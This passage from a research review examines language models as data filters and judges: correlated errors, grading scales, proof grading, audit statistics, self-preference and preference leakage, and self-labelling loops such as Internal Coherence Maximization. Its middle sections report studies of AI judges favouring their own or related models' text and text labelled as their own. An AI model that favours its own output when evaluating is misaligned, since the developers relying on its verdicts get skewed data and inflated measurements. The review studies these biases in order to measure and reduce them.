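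Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem with right-or-wrong verdicts. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

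The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the answers counted as wrong were on ambiguous sentences that people also disagree about. But on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine votes were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

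Using models from different developers didn't solve this, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Asking one model the same question repeatedly may add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of juries built from a single Qwen3 model, so nine such votes would be barely more informative than one. Averaging eight ratings did help in Lail and Markham's tests, but many of the failures there were ties, which are easy to break.

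### Three human-rated demonstrations

Showing a judge how people rated similar answers could reduce the shared error, because it adds information from people. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on the health benchmark with up to three human-rated demonstrations per prompt. They report that correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.081 for unmodified judges to 0.184 for a trained judge that also saw demonstrations.

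That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 0.081 is an average over three models, while the 0.184 belongs to one of them, sarvam-m, a 24-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-m's own results separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the training:

| Sarvam-m | No demonstrations | Up to three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.106 | 0.184 |
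| Best version trained on human labels | 0.136 | 0.184 |

The demonstrations account for the whole gain in the overall figure, with or without training. With training, however, the judge improved on all four rubrics, whereas with demonstrations alone its ratings of completeness stayed about the same. The effect of demonstrations alone also varied by model, raising Gemma 3's correlation from 0.124 to 0.166 but Aya Expanse's only from 0.011 to 0.019.

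The demonstrations did more than correct how the judge used the rating scale. When the researchers instead rescaled a trained judge's scores to fit 160 human-rated answers, their correlation with human ratings reached only 0.144.

Still, a correlation of 0.184 is very low for a filter. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves and the filter kept the half of the answers that the judge rated highest, about 56% of the kept answers would also be in the half that people rated highest. The judge would reach 53% before training and without demonstrations, and choosing at random would give 50%. Going from two demonstrations to three raised the trained judge's correlation from 0.178 to 0.184. It is unknown whether a hundred would raise it much further.

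### Grading scales

Models and people may also use rating scales differently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 (such as GPT-4o), rate 150 items on three scales. They averaged each group's ratings and measured absolute agreement, which, unlike correlation, penalises a judge that ranks everything correctly but always scores two points too high.

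| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–10 scale, a common choice for filters, did worst overall and for five of the six models. But the differences were small, each task had only 25 items, and 0–10 was the best scale for open-ended chat. A developer could reasonably start with 0–5 without expecting much improvement.

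The kind of task mattered far more. Agreement on all 150 items looks excellent because tasks with clear answers and widely spread scores dominate the total. For developers filtering chat data, agreement is likely to be closer to 0.5 than to 0.85.

### Stronger judges on proofs and factual answers

Several of these judges are older models, and better ones might agree with people more. The best recent evidence comes from grading mathematical proofs, which experts can do fairly reliably.

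Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured accuracy and consistency separately. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models judged competition proofs without seeing a correct solution. Accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. It ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models trailed by up to about 10% in accuracy but by up to 25% in consistency, which is how often three runs gave the same verdict. A developer who compared judges by consistency would therefore overestimate how much less accurate the smaller models are.

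The prompt mattered even for the strongest models. Strict instructions to check every step cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because it began to reject correct proofs. The smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty step and approved it, or filled a gap in the argument themselves without marking it as an error.

Naik and colleagues reduced these mistakes by calling the same model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepting a proof only if the model approved it at least eight times. On one set of proofs, this raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. It worked better than Kohli's panel, presumably because Naik's team prompted the model to look for different kinds of error.

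Judging quality is easier with a correct solution to compare against. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave model judges a correct solution for each of 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass-or-fail decision on 85.5% of the proofs and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B on 87.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. A judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%, because humans had failed most of the proofs.

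On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel also combined three cheap judges. Both rules in the table would have made a useful filter.

| Rule | Share of kept proofs that are good | Share of good proofs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34% | 100% |
| At least two of three judges pass it | 74% | 91% |
| All three judges pass it | 86% | 78% |

Even with the strictest rule, about one in seven of the kept proofs was one that people had failed.

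Partial credit is harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had experts and models mark 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. On a measure of agreement that penalises large differences most, two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The sample is small, and planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones. But training data rarely comes with a marking scheme, so a filter's agreement with experts on new problems may be closer to the lower figure.

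Agreement also depends on which model wrote the candidates. In *GTBench* (2026), a judge accepted 82% of GPT-5's graph-theory proofs and human experts accepted 81%. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the judge accepted 36% and the experts 21%, so the experts rejected at least 15 of every 36 proofs that the judge accepted. In a review of only 44 proofs in research-level mathematics, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts confirmed 67% to 83% of those a judge had accepted, depending on which model wrote them.

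Newer models are better at mathematics and will probably grade proofs better too. For code, a developer can often run tests instead of having a model rate the code. Including the correct answer in the prompt makes short factual answers easy to grade, as it did for the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested.

Long factual answers are harder to judge because a model may not have access to the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight judges with researchers who had chosen between the scientific answers in 12,249 pairs. Only the researchers could open the cited papers. When one answer's citations were more varied by a typical amount, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Gemma and Qwen also strongly preferred longer answers, while length had no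 clear effect on people's choices. These results measure preference rather than truth, but they suggest that a judge without sources may partly reward the appearance of good research.

### How to audit a filter

Agreement varies so much with the task, the prompt and the origin of the candidates that a developer has to measure each filter on its own data. The audit takes a few hundred human labels:

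1. Fix the judge, the prompt and the threshold.
2. Draw a random sample of the kept examples and another of the discarded ones.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and hide the judge's ratings. Have two people independently label each example as fit for training or not, and a third settle any disagreements.
4. Calculate the error rate in each sample, with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the calculation for each topic and language.

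Suppose that a filter keeps 20,000 of 100,000 candidates, and people find 20 bad examples among 200 kept ones. The estimated error rate $\hat p$ is 10%. With $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 6.6\% \text{ to } 14.9\%$$

The kept set therefore probably contains between 1,300 and 3,000 bad examples.

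The sample of discarded examples often matters just as much, because inspecting the kept examples can't show how much good data was discarded. If 30 of 200 discarded examples turn out to be good, the rate is 15%, with an interval from 10.7% to 20.6%. Across 80,000 discarded examples, that is about 12,000 good ones. If the kept set contains 18,000 good examples, the filter has removed about 40% of the good data.

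A filter can have a low overall error rate and still barely work in one language. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. Dividing 200 labels among eight languages leaves 25 for each, which is too few to detect such differences reliably. Five errors in 25 examples, for instance, gives an interval from 9% to 39% for the error rate. The developer should draw a larger sample from each language that matters, then weight the results by each language's share of the data.

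These intervals account for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. If people wrongly reject 5% of good examples, even a perfect filter will seem to have a 5% error rate. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark to only 58% of solutions, though their marks were within a point of each other on 85%. A yes-or-no label is easier to agree on, but the developer should still report how often the two labellers agreed.

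Confidence intervals also come out too narrow when related examples are treated as independent. Grayzel's 200 proofs came from only 30 problems, so he checked his comparisons by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs. A web dataset with many pages from one site should likewise be resampled by site.

A developer who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs a fresh sample to test it. During his analysis, Grayzel noticed that requiring all three judges to agree seemed to work best. He predicted that this rule would also do best on 600 proofs he hadn't yet examined, but it only tied with the other combinations. The best single judge also changed, from GPT-OSS-120B on the first 200 proofs to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 1,000, so 200 labels are enough to identify a bad filter but too few to choose between two good ones.

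## Does a model favour its own text when it selects data?

A filter's errors can also depend on who wrote the candidate. Many fine-tuning sets mix human answers with answers from several models, and in self-filtering the judge may have written some of the candidates. If a judge overrates its own text, the filter will keep too much of it. Recent measurements suggest that many judges do this, though much less than early estimates suggested, and that they also favour text from closely related models.

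Nearly all the judges below worked from instructions alone, and none had more than two demonstrations. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a judge's choices, but measured only whether judges then favoured those models. None of the studies measured how self-preference in a filter changes what the target model learns, so any claim about that effect is an inference.

### When a preference is a bias

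A model shows self-preference when it favours its own answers over another model's answers of equal quality. Suppose a model compares its answers with a weaker model's and prefers its own on 90 questions out of 100. If its answers really are better on those 90 questions, those choices are correct and don't show self-preference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as quality plus bias, much like the earlier formula for ratings. If $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and its rival, and $b_A$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, the judge prefers its own with probability $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$. A raw win rate mixes the two. To separate them, the researchers subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give:

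$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

They estimated the second term with a panel of three models from other families, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. The panel chose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated itself, though that figure alone would look like mild self-preference.

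Bias on this measure was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The smaller model's score may have little to do with favouritism. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers are nearly always worse, it will appear to have a bias of almost 50 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and find another model's answer that failed in the same way. With $s_J$ for the probability that judge $J$ votes for an answer over a fixed better one, the bias on question $x$ is

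$$\Delta(x) = s_J(x, \text{own bad answer}) - s_J(x, \text{other model's bad answer})$$

A judge that is guessing gives both answers the same chance of winning, so the difference is zero. When the researchers reran the experiments of four earlier papers this way, an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference disappeared, and about half the results lost statistical significance. On one set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma-2-9B still had a gap of 22.9 points.

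Some models seem to favour other text over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models compared their own answers with others that two outside judges had scored within a quarter of a point of them on a ten-point scale. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured the others. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

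The baseline comes from the judge's choices between pairs of other models' answers. It is meant to remove the judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but as defined it can't. It counts every pair in both directions, so it always equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones would therefore appear biased against itself.

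### Holding the answer fixed

Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers anonymised and in random order. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight judges showed the effect.

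| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Places higher than other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The win rates in the middle column reflect the quality of a model's answers as well as its bias towards them. Opus appears the most biased by this measure, but the other judges also ranked its answers second on average, so its own ranking could raise them by only about one place. Qwen appears to show little bias because its answers were the weakest of the eight, yet it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

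This design shows that a judge ranks its own answers differently from how other judges rank them, but not which ranking is right. For example, a model that gives unusual weight to drug doses will include doses in its answers and rank answers that include them higher, and doctors might agree with that ranking. The doctors' blind review was still incomplete when the paper appeared.

### Labels that say "yours"

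If a judge favours its own text because of its style, the advantage should vanish when the text isn't in the model's own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times, and wrote nothing itself. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

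The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After adjustment for selection quality and how strictly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. The near-zero estimate depends heavily on that exclusion, although a second analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

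The second experiment added labels. The researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated about equally, and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

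The label moved the average rating by 0.43 points, and the true source made no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their blind ratings, six of them rated selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings.

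Ansari and colleagues also revealed the source, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Their result probably differs because they showed model names. A judge may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas "your own" tells it directly that it wrote the text.

A filter's prompt should therefore not identify who wrote a candidate. Datasets often store the generating model's name next to each answer, so the name can easily end up in the prompt. Asking a model to grade an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation also marks that answer as its own. Source names in many-shot demonstrations could do further harm, since the judge might learn to associate sources with grades.

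### Text by relatives

A developer might try to avoid self-preference by having a different model from the same family judge the text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using judges from four open-weight families and letting no judge rate its own text. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none.

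The researchers then held the candidate's family fixed and compared judges. Yi's answers received 42.1% support from the other three families' judges and 49.7% from Yi's own. All four families received more support from their own judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, averaging 6.7. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce this difference. The true effect could be larger, because judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the analysis counts a reversal as a tie.

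The medical rankings point the same way. Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but they don't separate a model's preference for itself from its preference for its sibling. The two published averages are enough to do so. Let $s$ be the number of places by which a judge favours its own answer, relative to judges from other families, and $t$ the number by which it favours its sibling's. The sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the first average and one of the two family judges in the second, so

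$$s - \frac{t}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{s + t}{2} = 1.27$$

which gives $s \approx 1.39$ and $t \approx 1.16$. On average, a sibling favoured an answer more than 80% as much as the model that wrote it. Asking the sibling for a second opinion would remove very little of the bias.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because that model was trained on data from the judge or a related model, a bias that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

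The leakage score is based on the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average. The final score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
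|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero whether the student was Mistral or a larger Qwen model, so leakage doesn't arise between every pair of models. The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose the better of two responses to each prompt and the students trained on those choices. It was −2.7% when the students had only four of the generator's examples in their prompts and no fine-tuning.

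Leakage makes filters hard to evaluate. If a developer selects data with one judge and then tests the trained model with the same judge or a related model, some of the measured improvement may only reflect the judge's preferences. The 5.2% score suggests that a judge passes on some of its preferences by choosing data, though less than by writing it. The AlpaGasus experiment used ChatGPT as the filter and GPT-4 as the judge, which may be part of why its gains appeared in GPT-4's verdicts but not on MMLU.

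### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

The first prominent explanation was that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could tell their own news summaries from those written by people and other models, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own. This is a correlation, and Roytburg and colleagues found much less bias in a set of experiments that included these summaries. Preference leakage also does not seem to need recognition. The judges tested by Li and colleagues were roughly no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinct styles.

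Familiarity explains more of the blind results. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges tend to prefer text they find easy to predict (text with low perplexity). In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave tokens in text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in text from other families. Controlling for this difference cut the same-family effect by 61%, although this is only an association.

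Familiarity and shared training data are hard to separate, since models trained on the same text will assign high probability to the same phrases. Neither explains why a false label changes the rating of the same text. The label effect probably has a separate cause, so removing it will not remove a bias that comes from familiarity or shared training data, and vice versa.

### Fine-tuning the judge on human text

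If a model favours its own text because it is familiar, fine-tuning the model on human text should reduce that preference. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 15,000 questions with answers written by people, by one Llama model or by several models. The fine-tuned models then compared summaries of 100 news articles. The table gives their average preference for Llama's summaries over the others. A score of 0 means no preference, and the ranges cover data from generators of different sizes.

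| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model's answers | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several models' answers | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Human text reduced the preference most, but the small judge may have stopped telling good summaries from bad ones. After training on human answers, it chose every source's summaries almost exactly half the time, as a judge that couldn't tell them apart would. The study can't rule this out because it didn't match the summaries for quality. The Llama summaries also came from the original models. Fine-tuning changed the judge's style, so the summaries counted as its own no longer quite matched how it wrote.

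After training, the large judge still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones (0.498, down from 0.620). In a pool that mixes human and model text, this preference may matter more than which model a judge favours.

### What one round does to the mix

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measures how strongly models prefer their own text to human text in job applications. The researchers took 2,245 résumés written before language models were in common use and had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. After statistical controls for writing quality, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times, a gap of 82 points. For the other large models, the gap was between 67 and 80 points. Models showed a weaker preference for their own summaries over those of other models, and GPT-4o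 favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

They also simulated a shortlist in which five human and five model-written summaries of the same five people competed for four places. The model-written ones were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place, depending on the occupation. As a filter, suppose that the pool holds 5,000 human and 5,000 model-written candidates of equal quality, and that the filter keeps 4,000. If each model text is 60% more likely to survive, and a fraction $k$ of the human texts is kept, then

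$$5000k + 5000(1.6k) = 4000$$

so $k$ is about 0.31. The filter keeps 1,538 human texts and 2,462 model texts, and the human share falls from 50% to 38%. At 23%, it falls to 45%. The paper sometimes uses "more likely" for a difference between two rates instead of a ratio, and on that reading the shift would be larger. On the other hand, the simulation only guaranteed that the summaries described the same people. Some of the model-written ones may simply have been clearer.

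A strict filter makes the distortion worse. In the next example, human and model texts are again equally good and equally common, and their ratings follow the same bell curve, except that the judge adds half a standard deviation to the ratings of its own text.

| Threshold | Human texts kept | Model texts kept | Human share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the human average | 50% | 69% | 42% |
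| One standard deviation above it | 16% | 31% | 34% |
| Two standard deviations above it | 2.3% | 6.7% | 25% |

The kept set also loses quality because weaker model-written texts replace better human-written ones. All of this happens in a single pass, before the trained model selects any data for the next round.

### Remedies and how far they go

Hiding the source is easy and should prevent the label effect, but the medical judges were biased even when no names were shown. Telling the judge to ignore the source is less dependable. In the résumé study, an instruction not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3 70B's preference from 79 points to 30, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72 to 60.

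Xu and colleagues got larger reductions by letting two very small Llama models vote alongside the main judge, and GPT-4o's preference fell from 82 points to 30. Much of this drop would have occurred even if the two added votes had been random. That would have halved the main judge's preference, to 41 points, but also halved its ability to pick the better résumé.

Rewriting all the candidates in one style addresses familiarity more directly. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. But ordinary paraphrasing did not reduce preference leakage in tests by Li and colleagues, where the gap between the judge's two kinds of error rose from 17.8 to 18.7. Calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3. Another drawback of rewriting is that the filter rates the rewritten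 text, while the target model will train on the original.

Yang and colleagues had judge models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 70%. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%.

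When the pool contains the target model's own text, a judge from another model family is better, and a third family should test the trained model. This addresses favouritism between models. It may do little to improve the ratings of human text, which the Llama judges rated below both their own output and that of other companies' models, and it doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

The developer can check for remaining bias by extending the audit of kept and discarded examples. People label a sample from each source without knowing who wrote it, and the developer compares how often the filter kept the good examples from each. A difference in keep rates between examples of equal quality is the bias that matters for the mix. With 200 good examples from each of two sources and a keep rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, which is too wide to detect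 the 6.7-point family effect. Narrowing it to five points takes about 770 good examples from each source.

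## What happens when a model trains on data it has chosen and then chooses again?

A judge that favours one kind of text changes the mix of a training set in a single pass. If the model that trained on that set then helps to choose the next one, the second change builds on the first. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. A model writes candidates, or a developer collects them.
2. A judge grades them, possibly with demonstrations in its prompt.
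3. The target model trains on the candidates with the best grades.
4. The trained model becomes the next judge, writes the next candidates or supplies the next demonstrations.

Outside information can enter at the first step, as text that no model in the loop wrote, or at the second, as an answer key, a test or a human label. Otherwise, everything in later rounds comes from the first model. Prompting the many-shot judge with GPT-4o's own grades was one round of such a loop, without the training.

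### The arithmetic of repeated selection

Suppose that long and short answers are equally good and equally common, and that a filter keeps 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones. Let $p_t$ be the share of long answers among the candidates in round $t$. If each trained model reproduces the mix it trained on, the next share is

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.6\,p_t}{0.6\,p_t + 0.4\,(1-p_t)}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by 1.5. After five rounds the ratio is $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, which means 88% of the answers are long.

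Now let a fraction $\lambda$ of each round's training data be unfiltered outside data, half long and half short:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{0.6\,p_t}{0.6\,p_t + 0.4\,(1-p_t)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the share stops changing when $p^2 + 0.25p - 0.5 = 0$, which gives $p \approx 0.59$.

| Outside data | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
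| None | 60% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 59% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Outside data limits the drift, but if there is only a small amount, the drift can still be large. The calculation assumes that the judge's bias stays the same. If the trained model is used as the next judge, and judges rate familiar text more highly, the bias could grow with each round.

The same equation is also the best argument for self-filtering. With correct and wrong examples in place of long and short ones, it predicts that a mediocre judge raises accuracy from 50% to 88% in five rounds. Whether the loop helps therefore depends on what the judge prefers, and on whether that preference still matches correctness after the model has trained on the data it chose.

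### When selection adds information

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model may struggle to solve an equation but have no trouble substituting a proposed solution into it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. If a judge keeps a fraction $a$ of the correct answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, filtering raises the share of correct answers by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

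This gap is zero if the judge can't tell right from wrong ($a = b$), and close to zero if nearly all the answers are already right or nearly all are wrong. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models that verify their own outputs, filter them and train on the result. It found that a variant of the gap grows steadily with pretraining compute, so larger models should have more to gain from self-filtering.

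A model that grades its own answers with no outside help learns nothing new about the world, because its verdicts depend only on what its weights already contain. It can still improve, since models often fail to use everything they know when they write an answer. An outside check does add information. If the model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, learning whether one particular answer is right supplies

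$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is a full bit at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.08 at $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$, so an answer key is most informative on problems that the model solves about half the time.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe the closest thing to many-shot self-labelling. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset without any human labels. Each item $x_i$ is a claim, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and its label $y_i$ is True or False. The method searches for a set of labels $D$ in which the other labelled examples, used as demonstrations, make each label easy to predict:

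$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Labelling everything True would also make each label easy to predict. The full objective therefore subtracts $I(D)$, a count of contradictions, such as two solutions with different answers that both have the label True:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

The search works as follows:

1. Give eight random items random labels.
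2. Pick an item, put the other labelled items in the prompt, and take whichever label the model finds more probable.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest $U$.
4. Accept the result if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ decreases during the search.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to items that already have labels.

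With the published settings, the search accepts a fall of 5 in $U$ with probability 0.61 at the first step and about 0.02 at the thousandth, which lets it escape from poor early labels. The separate repair step is necessary because a contradiction subtracts only 2 from $U$ (the sum counts each pair twice). At the starting value of $\alpha = 50$, a 4% drop in the probability of a single label subtracts about as much.

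Wen and colleagues used the labels in many-shot prompts, with up to 160 demonstrations on one task, and to fine-tune Llama models. The table compares test accuracy across three sources of training labels.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
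| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

These are impressive results for a method with no labels. In the Alpaca comparison, though, each training example had one person's label while the test used the majority of four, so ICM beat noisy human labels and might not beat careful ones. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so their labels would have been a poor standard.

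In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the models did worse. The suggested reason is that ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. Such errors may do less harm than random ones, but they are still a problem for a filter because they are systematic, and training on them gives the model no signal that they are wrong.

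Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so this version of ICM used fine-tuning instead of demonstrations. Anthropic's own reward model gave the assistant the same average score as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code. When they tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average.

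### How well the result holds up

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried to reproduce ICM with the original code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 items. They confirmed their settings with the original researchers and heard of similar problems elsewhere. Wen and colleagues, however, reported that one of them had replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

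Much of the gain from ICM doesn't require the full method. Few-shot prompts with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no demonstrations and using many correct ones, presumably because they showed the model what the task was. A simpler loop closed 83% to 100% of that gap. It has the model label some examples, removes contradictions, uses the results as demonstrations for the next batch, and finishes with 128 demonstrations. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which made the baselines without ICM look somewhat worse than they should.

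The TruthfulQA result is flawed in both studies. The contradiction rule came from the correct labels and required answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. One obviously false answer could therefore determine the labels of several others that the model was unsure about.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels from outside the model improved by around 10 points. The self-labelling methods they tested gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They didn't run ICM at this size, where the compute needed would have been a problem because checking each new label means predicting all the existing ones again. Labelling $n$ items takes at least about $n^2/2$ predictions, which is 33,000 for 256 items and 450 million for 30,000.

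### A coherent labelling can be wrong

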